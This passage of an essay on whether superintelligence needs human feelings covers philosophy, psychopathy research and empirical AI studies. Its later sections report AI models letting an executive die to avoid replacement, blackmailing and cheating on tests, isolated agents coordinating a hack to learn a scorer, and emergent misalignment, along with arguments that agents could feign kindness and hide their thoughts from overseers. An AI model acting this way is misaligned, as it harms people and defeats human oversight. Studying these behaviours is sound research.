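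This exception is more serious than it looks. Heylighen thinks the training texts are very unlikely to contain plans for murder, which may be true of most public documents but not of crime novels. A system that predicts human writing well must be able to continue a murderer's diary as well as a sermon, so it would learn cruel human values as well as kind ones. The prompt and later training would determine which values guided its answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave as he predicts.

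Heylighen also denies that language models feel anything. They have no body to keep alive, and he says they have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values. Yet he calls their intelligence remarkable. If he is right on both points, a system can be very capable without feelings, as long as it has learned what is relevant. His argument therefore supports the claim that intelligence needs values much better than the claim that it needs feelings.

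Like Boudry and Friederich, he makes an exception for AI agents that reproduce independently of people, which he thinks might compete with humans for electricity. These agents would have plenty of values for judging what was relevant, but concern for humans might not be among them.

### Relevance for other goals

The board game Go shows how a machine can learn what is relevant to a goal that has nothing to do with human welfare. Nick Land recalls in *Primordial Abstraction* (2019) that Go, with its 361 points, seemed far too large for a computer to master by brute force. Many people thought it required a strategic intuition that machines lacked. In 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position, so it had to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

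The two networks did for AlphaGo roughly what Heylighen's selectors do for an animal. AlphaGo began by studying human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, developed its sense of relevance without human examples. It started with only the rules, learned to tell good moves from bad ones by playing against itself, and became stronger than the original.

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of practice games. Heylighen's argument mainly concerns goals that an agent pursues in the real world, which lacks these advantages. An agent that wanted paperclips would have to learn about mines, shipping and tax law, mostly from slow, ambiguous feedback. His argument may well show that such an agent would be hard to train from nothing.

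However, people often learn what is relevant to unfamiliar goals. A poacher learns to notice broken twigs and the direction of the wind, and if Arbital's aliens paid a fortune for each paperclip, many people would soon learn to spot cheap wire. The poacher relies on inherited feelings, such as curiosity and the fear of getting caught, but he can know a great deal about elephants without feeling any kindness toward them.

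Something can therefore be highly relevant to an agent that doesn't care about it. A con man has to notice a widow's loneliness to exploit it, and he may notice it before her friends do. A superintelligent agent that needed human cooperation would have reason to learn in detail what humans feel, whether or not it cared about those feelings for their own sake.

Heylighen might answer that a mind with only one goal would be too rigid to be very intelligent. He argues that organisms adapt well partly because their values conflict, so one value can keep another from going to extremes. If he is right, a superintelligence would not be a pure paperclip maximizer. But it could have many conflicting goals, such as curiosity, security and a love of symmetry, and still give no weight to human life.

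Specialization doesn't settle whether intelligence needs human feelings either. *orthogonality is expensive* attributes the inefficiency of full generality to no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no single method is best at every possible problem. An AI that spent all day talking to people might therefore become specialized in understanding them, but a con man can also understand people well without caring about them.

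### Goals that change as a mind improves

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, offers a different objection in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving every agent the same ones. She therefore rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital defends. She also rejects an opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that all agents' goals converge as they become more intelligent.

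As Taylor understands the strong form, it implies that the shortest program for an agent with a certain goal would have roughly this length:

length of the program ≈ length needed for the intelligence + length needed for the goal + a constant

This would be wrong if some goals could reuse machinery the agent already needed for thinking. Adding those goals would take less new machinery than the sum suggests, so some combinations of intelligence and goals would be more natural than others.

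Taylor also argues that an agent has to state its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, and that greater intelligence changes what it thinks exists. A child who wants to stop the sun from going out at night will have to want something else after learning some astronomy. Petersen asked whether a staple counts as a paperclip, but Taylor suspects more broadly that paperclips are a natural thing to care about only at around the human level of intelligence. A mind that described the world entirely in terms of physics might have to translate its old goal into those terms, and there could be several ways to do this, none of them obviously correct.

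Taylor also argues that it is hard to separate what an agent believes from what it values. Suppose one driver thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a child will run into the road and gives such an accident a weight of 1,000. A second driver thinks the chance is 1 in 200 and gives the accident a weight of 2,000. Both put the expected harm of driving fast at 10, so both slow down if getting home sooner is worth less than 10 to them. Someone watching could not tell which driver thought an accident more likely and which cared more about avoiding it. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too. She admits this is one of her weaker arguments. The drivers' behavior doesn't reveal their beliefs and values separately, but a machine's designers could still store the two separately.

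Taylor doubts that such a separation would last in a powerful system. An agent that calculated perfectly would need far too much computing power, so real agents have to take shortcuts. She models a thinker with limited resources using logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Many small programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. Some statements can never be settled, and their probabilities could end up almost anywhere, but they still shift over time to become consistent with the others. If an agent's values behaved like these probabilities, they would change as the agent reflected, and two agents could still end up with different values.

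Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, but she concedes that it isn't clear what this number measures. Logical induction is a theory of mathematical belief, and showing that desire works the same way would take further argument.

Even if Taylor is right, humans might not be any safer. She says her thesis doesn't imply that superintelligences would be morally good. Wei Dai points out in reply that giving AI the right values is as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those resemble ours. For enhanced humans, Taylor's view is more worrying than the orthogonality thesis, because it implies that a posthuman's parental love and sense of fairness might change as her intelligence grew.

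### Intelligence as its own goal

Land comes much closer to the diagonal view. He starts from the shared instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called basic AI drives. In a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that these are the only real purposes. He writes that final goals in nature have only ever come from the "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that everything animals want for its own sake began as a means to something else and then outgrew that role. A taste for sweetness, for example, presumably began as a way of finding energy. Land thinks intelligence is the most useful means, so an advanced mind would come to want more intelligence for its own sake.

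Land rewrites the story of Gandhi and the pill to make his argument more persuasive. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land thinks that anyone who refuses the pill must trust something more than intelligence, and can't argue for refusing without relying on intelligence. But Gandhi has other options. He could study the pill first, or look for a safer way to become more intelligent. He could also trust reasoning to tell him what is true without wanting to be as intelligent as possible.

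Pollack accepts that Land may be right about where human values came from, at least if nothing exists beyond nature. But he argues that people would then be free to choose any goals they liked, and he chooses human ones. Land's claim about origins also seems to count against his conclusion that only Omohundro's drives are real purposes. If means can grow into ends, parental care and friendship have already done so, and people want them for their own sake. Engineers can also train a machine to pursue a goal that no animal ever had, so a rule about what nature has produced need not apply to it.

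Land and Heylighen both reject the orthogonality thesis, but Heylighen expects capable language models to absorb human values, whereas Land expects a runaway intelligence to abandon human values and welcomes this. An agent that wanted only to become more intelligent would have a use for land and electricity that people also need.

### Psychopathy and intelligence

Psychopaths, whose concern for others is weak, are Arnhart's example of people without the social desires. They provide a rough test of whether intelligence depends on those desires. If it depended on them heavily, psychopaths should be noticeably less intelligent than other people.

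The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first formal criteria for psychopathy, thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. Later research has not supported him. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reports that the relationship between psychopathy and intelligence is generally weak. A 2013 meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found no consistent relationship. A larger one, published by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues in 2019, found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and overall psychopathy.

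A correlation that small accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in intelligence. If both traits followed bell curves, about 52 percent of people with above-average psychopathy would have below-average intelligence, compared with 50 percent if the traits were unrelated. Within psychopathy, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that charm and manipulativeness went with slightly higher intelligence, and emotional coldness with slightly lower intelligence. Coldness is the trait most relevant to the predator argument, so this slightly supports the view that feeling and intelligence are connected.

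Intelligence tests don't measure how well somebody makes decisions. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* describes a study in which about 60 offenders took a short reasoning test and played a gambling game with dice. In the standard version, players know the odds. A bet on a single number wins 1,000 if it comes up and loses 1,000 otherwise, so it loses about 667 on average. A bet on four numbers at once wins or loses only 100, and it gains about 33 on average.

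Callous offenders did no worse than the others at reasoning or making decisions. Callousness correlated at 0.19 with reasoning and 0.18 with good decisions, neither statistically significant, but antisocial traits correlated at −0.35 with good decisions. Poor decisions therefore seem to go with the antisocial side of psychopathy, and coldness toward others may do little to cause them. With only 60 people, the researchers could easily have missed a weak relationship, and offenders who have been caught may make worse decisions than psychopaths who have not.

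### Knowing right from wrong without caring

Even if psychopaths can reason, they might not understand morality. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study by James Blair, who found that psychopathic patients had trouble distinguishing moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it.

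In 2010, by contrast, Maaike Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. They gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and two comparison groups, offenders without psychopathy and healthy people. In each dilemma, somebody could harm one person to save several others. All three groups thought it less acceptable to do this by physical contact, such as a push, than from a distance, and the psychopaths' overall pattern of judgments matched that of the others. However, the study included only 14 psychopaths, and an offender can easily give the expected answer to a hypothetical question.

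Other researchers have compared what people judge to be right with what they say they would do. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that psychopathic traits affected only what people said they would do. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, psychopaths may understand that an act is wrong but lack enough motivation to avoid it. This is close to what externalists about moral motivation would predict, though strong internalists could say that the psychopaths were not making real moral judgments.

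People with psychopathic traits are also somewhat more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* describes a Chinese study of 869 people that tested whether this reflects more concern for the outcome or less reluctance to break moral rules. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.15 with that reluctance, which accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation, and of −0.02 with the wish to bring about the best result. The more psychopathic participants apparently minded the killing a little less but cared no more about saving lives. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of similar research, reports that the weaker response to moral norms is robust, while the evidence about concern for consequences is mixed.

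Psychopaths may still have gaps in their understanding. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found in three studies that psychopathy had little effect on judgments about physical harm but impaired judgments about causing fear. Psychopaths also tend to respond weakly to other people's fear. Perhaps people who lack a certain feeling find it harder to see why causing it in others is wrong. A machine might learn from descriptions of fear why it is wrong to frighten people, but it would then be relying on people who had felt fear.

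Psychopaths may have more capacity for empathy than they normally use. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands touching each other, sometimes lovingly and sometimes painfully. The researchers also touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to see which brain regions responded. When the men simply watched the films, these regions responded less in the psychopaths than in the others. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the difference became much smaller.

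*Rational, emotional, or both?* similarly reports that psychopaths can respond to emotional information when they pay attention to it but don't seem to use it in later decisions. Brain activity is not the same as sympathy, and someone could vividly imagine another person's pain to threaten them more effectively. But these results support the idea that having an ability is different from being inclined to use it. A superintelligent agent might be able to model human suffering in great detail but do so only when it was useful.

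### People who think well and decide badly

Damage to one part of the brain seems at first to suggest that intelligence needs feelings. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumor when he was 35. He lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Afterward he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt after a bad business venture and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing each one's seating plan, menu and atmosphere.

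This looks much like the frame problem. EVR could think of endless considerations, but he couldn't tell which were worth his time. To explain this, Damasio proposed that people normally have quick bodily reactions to the options they are considering, such as a sinking feeling about a bad one, and that these reactions leave them fewer options to think through. He called this the somatic marker hypothesis, from the Greek word for body.

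Antoine Bechara and his colleagues, including Damasio, designed the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to measure the problem. Players choose cards one at a time from four decks without knowing what each contains. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but each set of ten cards also carries $1,250 in fines. In the other two, every card pays $50, and each set of ten carries $250 in fines. Ten cards from a high-paying deck therefore lose $250 overall, while ten from a low-paying deck gain $250. Healthy people gradually learned to prefer the low-paying decks, but patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the high-paying ones.

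In 1997 the same group measured how much 10 healthy people and 6 patients sweated as they played. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, but the patients never did. The healthy players also began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. Three of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

Other researchers have disputed what the task shows. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail in 2004 and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to choose them. If so, healthy players may not need bodily hunches to do well. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah moved the losses earlier, patients with ventromedial damage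 did about as well as healthy people. The patients' main difficulty with the task might therefore be unlearning an earlier preference.

That explanation accounts for the card game results better than it explains why EVR spent evenings choosing restaurants. Damage to this region clearly can ruin someone's practical judgment and leave measured intelligence almost intact, though nobody is certain why. But the task measures reactions to the player's own gains and losses, so it gives no reason to think that a good decision-maker needs pity.

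EVR's case also resembles psychopathy in some ways, and Damasio and his colleagues called his condition "acquired sociopathy". In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio reported that EVR could still reason well about moral and social problems on paper. But he had grown up with an undamaged brain and had learned these things before his operation. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly, showed little guilt and, unlike EVR, reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two people are a very small sample, but their cases suggest that a child may need certain feelings to learn morality, even if an adult can remember it without them. This is the kind of dependence that Railton suggested, at least for humans.

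### From human brains to other minds

Psychopaths are an imperfect model of a superintelligent agent without natural desires, since they keep most ordinary human appetites. They also grew up among people who mostly cared about others and who taught them to speak and reason. Their intelligence might depend on an upbringing that a society of psychopaths could not have provided. A language model is perhaps in a similar position, since it learns from people who have feelings.

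Even so, the evidence from psychopaths can support the predator argument more than the evidence from brain damage can weaken it. One very intelligent person with little concern for others, such as Armstrong's example of Shirō Ishii, is enough to show that intelligence doesn't require much concern. The evidence from brain damage can show at most that human minds require feelings, not that every intelligent mind does. A human may need a sinking feeling to reject a bad option quickly, but AlphaGo rejected bad moves using a learned estimate of its chance of winning.

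None of these studies included anyone with superhuman intelligence, or anyone who completely lacked concern for others. A link between feeling and intelligence that is too weak to notice in humans could become important in a far more capable mind, but this research provides no evidence that it would.

The research applies much more directly to enhanced humans, because they would have human brains. If engineers removed most of a person's emotions, they might well produce someone like EVR, who could do well on tests but would struggle to run a business, let alone conquer anybody. Removing only the person's pity would probably do much less damage to their judgment and would leave them with their anger, ambition and fear of losing.

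## What trained AI systems show about ability and motive

Researchers can try to remove something like pity from a language model while leaving the rest of it unchanged, which nobody can do with a person. They train a copy of the model further, then ask the copy and the original the same questions. If the extra training changes how the model treats people but not its abilities, ability and motive are separable in that model. If changing one disposition changes many others, the model's dispositions are probably linked. It may have learned these links from human writing, in which crooks are often cruel as well as dishonest.

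Here, a disposition means only a tendency to behave in a certain way. It is harder to tell whether a language model has anything like a final goal.

### How a language model gets its abilities and dispositions

In the text-prediction stage, which developers call pretraining, the model gives a probability to each word that might come next, and the developers adjust it to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −log₂(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

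Pretraining penalizes a language model more the less probability it gave to the actual next word. The penalty is 1 for a probability of 1/2 and 3 for a probability of 1/8. Heylighen argues that a model that learns from human text absorbs values along with facts. Pretraining therefore builds abilities and dispositions together, and the resulting model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice.

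Developers then train the model to answer in one voice, usually that of a helpful assistant. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to score answers so that its scores match their choices:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers, often with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model. This stage can make a model kinder or ruder without teaching it much chemistry, so it is the stage most likely to change dispositions without changing abilities.

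Developers also reward results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. This can improve a model's abilities, but it may change its dispositions by accident, since a program that tricks the tests earns the same reward as one that works.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, cite evidence that later training mostly changes a model's style and leaves the values it absorbed from text largely intact. If both claims are right, later training mostly selects among characters the model can already imitate. Selecting a different character could change the model's behavior without changing its knowledge.

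### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on a small set of about 6,000 examples in which someone asked for help with code and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including some in favor of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave almost none.

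The researchers also trained a version on flawed code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a security class. That version mostly behaved well. The flawed code was similar in both cases, so learning to write it can't have made the other version hostile. Perhaps it mattered what sort of person would give such an answer. A programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's website is more likely to be unpleasant in other ways than one who helps a teacher prepare a class.

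This result supports the separability of ability and motive, because a little training changed how the model answered questions about people without making it much less capable. It also suggests that the model's values are linked, since Betley and colleagues trained only one bad habit and the model developed several others.

The hostile model was also not indifferent to humans in the sense relevant to the predator argument. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to praise the enslavement of humans and good reason to keep quiet about it. Human writing contains plenty of resentment and lust for power, and a model that learns to imitate villains can acquire a villain's manner without any evolutionary history, though Yudkowsky thought it silly to expect such traits from a machine with no tribal past.

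Studies of the models' internal activity fit this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the change to internal patterns for characters, or personas, that a model already has before fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier research that found similar patterns of misaligned activity in separately fine-tuned models and changed the models' behavior by altering these patterns. The paper then examined the components that carry information from one word to another. Three of the five most involved in the misalignment were in the same places in every fine-tuned version.

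Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning worsened the model's answers across a broad range of questions, but much more on some than on others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, when it had read the question but not yet answered. The fine-tuning apparently brought out tendencies the model already had.

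Later experiments have made the effect look less universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download and train, and found consistent misalignment in only 2, both very large. Larger models tended to have more severe misalignment (a correlation of 0.67). Twelve models are a small sample, but greater ability didn't seem to protect against misalignment.

The models in that study usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping the training early prevented the broader misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 percent of the performance on the task. This is fairly direct evidence that ability and motive are separable, since the same model could have the new skill with or without the misalignment. But according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, stopping early removed the misalignment in one model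 and only suppressed its expression in another.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor features of the training data could strongly affect a model's apparent alignment. When a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, most of the effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples. With the lengths matched, training could still make the models misaligned and then aligned again, repeatedly. Some apparent changes in a model's character may therefore be responses to superficial features of the text.

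*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different mixtures of text, one of which included extra material about well-behaved AI. The extra material improved that model's behavior at first. But narrow training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports made all four models misaligned, and that model ended up about as misaligned as the others. The contrast with the 12 open models is partly due to different standards, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* counted misalignment only if it appeared consistently when the training was repeated from different random starting points.

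### Preferences about human lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave 23 models one pair of events after another and required each model to choose between them, with the options in both orders. From the choices, they estimated an average utility μ for each event and a variance σ², which measures how much that utility fluctuates:

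probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ uses the bell curve to convert a gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a gap of 1 gives about 84 percent. If no set of utilities can predict a model's choices well, the model has no consistent preferences.

The formula fitted larger models better, and their preferences contained fewer circles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three options were circular. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time.

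As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike. This counts against the idea that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, though not against the orthogonality thesis. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from much the same text. If so, we can infer little from their convergence about a machine that learned from something else. It is reassuring that more capable models also tended to be more opposed to AI gaining power by force, but not that they tended to be more opposed to changes in their own values.

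The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. The researchers asked about saving different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

"Utility Engineering" estimated how many lives in one country had the same utility to a model as one life in another. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was roughly equal to ten American lives. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Its developers probably didn't intend either preference.

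An exchange rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person could come from something milder than contempt for Americans. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries, *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan, and the denominator of the choice formula is 1. The exchange rate is then e^(0.46/0.2), or about 10. Yet this model would choose one Japanese person over one American only 68 percent of the time, and 100 Americans over one Japanese person only 68 percent of the time. Its main failing would be that the number of people involved barely affected its choices.

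Critics have focused on the wording of the prompt, which described two "observations about the state of the world" and asked which state the model would prefer. A model might take this as a choice between two pieces of news rather than a decision about who dies. It could then prefer the news that someone in a poor country has survived a terminal illness, because that is more surprising or suggests that hospitals there are improving.

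One critic reran the experiment with wording that made it explicit that saving one group meant the other group died. GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6.2 American lives for each Japanese life to about 1.7. Its rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match. He also reported that the rates moved much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering.

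Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such preferences were stable, using more than 1.2 million choices by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They put the same questions into different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models ranked kinds of outcomes in broadly much the same order, but exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A rate of four lives to one in a school essay might become ten to one in a news article.

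In the study's comparisons of countries, the preferences of the most capable model, Sonnet 4.6, varied most with the job. They differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between jobs, while the smallest model's did so in 15. This is compatible with the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models are more coherent, because they measured coherence mostly within one setting. A model can have more consistent preferences within each job and still vary more between jobs.

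The wording of a prompt can also create an apparent link between intelligence and morality. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were more willing than other models to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test with the case of a runaway trolley that someone can divert toward a single victim. The original prompt had asked for advice and named the dilemma. When the new prompt did neither, all four models nearly always chose to save the larger number, whether or not they were reasoning models.

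### Preferences that don't motivate

People usually work for what they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first confirmed that seven fairly recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, had consistent preferences. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94 percent accuracy on average.

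The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving a number of people of some nationality. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome it ranked high and once for an outcome it ranked low. Other models judged the two pieces without knowing which was which.

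The judges preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. The models could do better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged the models to try hard. Even calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the figure to 61.2 percent.

These models worked harder when told to, but not when the work benefited a charity they consistently chose over another, so a general lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Their rankings look more like opinions they give when asked than goals they pursue. The prompt's description of what kind of writer the model was had more influence than the charity, as one would expect if a model's behavior depends on the character it is playing.

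However, when winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the model's work over work for no particular cause only 40.5 percent of the time. The models did worse work for bad causes without anyone asking them to. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, so this may be a trained reluctance. But because it affects unrelated work, it is a little closer to a motive than a ranking that affects nothing.

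Other ways of measuring preferences may predict behavior better. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models decisions with uncertain outcomes and inferred from their choices how they weighed those outcomes against each other. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. So how a model values some lives against others in a questionnaire is weak evidence of how it would act if it ran a hospital.

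The findings don't fit especially well with either the predator argument or the hope that machines will absorb human kindness. A superintelligent agent by definition pursues goals, but the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested may have hardly any goals of their own.

### When a life is at stake

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed models from several companies in fictional offices where they handled email and could take certain actions without approval. In the most extreme scenario, a model could prevent its own replacement by letting an executive die. Most of the models let the executive die in at least some runs, and some acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was wrong before they did it.

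This resembles the finding that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, and it is the nearest thing to direct evidence that a capable model can fail to protect human life. Anthropic stressed that the scenario was highly artificial. It gave the model a threat, an opportunity and few alternatives, as a thriller might, and the model may simply have continued the story, as it had learned to do. However, a model that was only playing a part could still harm a real executive.

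*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, examines what might drive such behavior. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and found a distinct pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model worked. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly. Strengthening the calm pattern had the opposite effect.

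The researchers didn't claim that the model feels anything, but something that works partly like an emotion can apparently change what the model does without changing what it knows. This is further evidence that ability and motive are separable. The model also learned these patterns from human writing, and they influence its behavior roughly as a reader of novels would expect. So even when this model behaves badly, it doesn't match the description of a mind with nothing human in it.

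Agents have also ignored limits outside fictional offices. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked. The attack shows a serious disregard for limits, but it tells us little about how the agents would treat human life, because nobody's life depended on what they did.

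### Byrnes on imitation and goal-directed search

Byrnes accepts that today's language models are mostly not ruthless, but he expects a superintelligent agent to be a "ruthless sociopath" unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. Random actions almost never start a successful company or produce a new science, so if an AI can do these things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

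One is goal-directed search, which he calls consequentialism. The AI looks for actions that will satisfy its preferences about the future. Reinforcement learning agents and planning programs work this way, and he says that people who have built them know they are ruthless by default. Such a program looks for the highest score by any available means. If its designers reward it when a human is happy, it may find that drugging the human works best. If they punish it for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

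The other explanation is imitation. A language model learns what a skilled human would write and then writes it. Since most humans aren't ruthless, the imitation isn't ruthless either. Heylighen holds a similar view, but Byrnes draws a much less comforting conclusion because he thinks imitation can't produce a superintelligence.

To explain why, he imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world inside and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry with no one to imitate. He thinks today's language models would fail because they would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and without a test of which ideas were good, their errors would pile up. With such a test, they would increasingly search for whatever passed it, and the influence of human writing would fade over the centuries.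 So he thinks either language models will never become superintelligent and another kind of AI will, or developers will change them until their abilities come mainly from search, and he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in both cases.

In one of many objections beneath the post, a reader pointed out that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language model training, which makes it less certain that imitation explains the models' abilities. The same reader asked why a model couldn't learn by imitation how humans pursue goals, including their usual restraint. On this view, a good enough imitation of human scientists would invent new things. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person who has learned a subject, but not how the person learned it, at least not well enough to create a new subject. His example was inventing linear algebra from nothing, which requires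 people to spend a long time getting used to each new concept before building on it.

This most important disagreement is about what models can learn rather than ethics. Models have since produced some striking new mathematics, but that isn't the same as making thousands of years of progress without outside help.

Another reader suggested that developers could keep training a model's character while it learned, so that search never took over completely. People also judge their experiences by values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes replied that character training depends on what words mean in human text. If everyone who wrote "I will be honest" had then told a lie, training a model on that sentence would make it lie. The further a model drifts from what it learned from people, the less reason there is to expect training on such words to have its usual effect.

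The experiments on narrow training give some support to both views. They show that a little training can displace a good character, and continual learning would involve a lot of training. But the character that replaced it also came from human writing, so these experiments don't yet show that the human influence wears off.

Several readers objected that humans search for ways to achieve their goals and are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but says that humans had to evolve social instincts to be this way. He imagines a retired nurse alone with her dying daughter in a blizzard, where no one could ever find out what she does, and expects that more than 90 percent of people in her place would try to comfort the daughter. He therefore accepts that goal-directed minds don't have to be ruthless, but argues that kindness needs a special cause and that nobody yet knows how to supply it to a machine.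 This is a more careful version of the predator argument's third premise, that nothing else would give such a being concern for human life.

One of these readers replied that the special cause might be as ordinary as how people choose friends and partners. They favor those who seem trustworthy, and pretending to care for years is difficult, so real kindness may have evolved because it was the easiest way to seem kind. If developers and other AIs kept checking an AI's behavior and could look inside it, the same pressure might make the AI kind too. Byrnes doubts this, because a clever agent that only pretended to be kind could act like a kind one whenever that helped it and behave differently when it didn't. He thinks people find pretending hard because lying upsets them, and lying might not upset a machine.

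His reply is strongest when nobody can see what the agent is thinking, which he says he is assuming. If overseers could read an agent's plans, pretending would be harder. But he warns that training an AI against such a check could also teach it to hide its thoughts.

Another commenter argued that an agent that searches for plans maximizes its own internal estimate of how good a situation is, rather than anything in the world directly. That estimate could depend on concepts such as keeping promises. But the commenter admitted that if the agent's concept of promise-keeping is slightly wrong, a powerful search may find plans that score highly because of the error and not because they keep the agent's promises.

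Some readers thought Byrnes was too generous to humans. They cited conquest, slavery-like colonial rule and factory farming, and argued that people restrain themselves largely because of incentives. He replied that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies isn't what most people mean by a ruthless sociopath, but he accepted that such an AI could still treat humans terribly. An AI that faithfully imitated humans would therefore not be indifferent to everyone, but people would still have to worry about whom it cared for.

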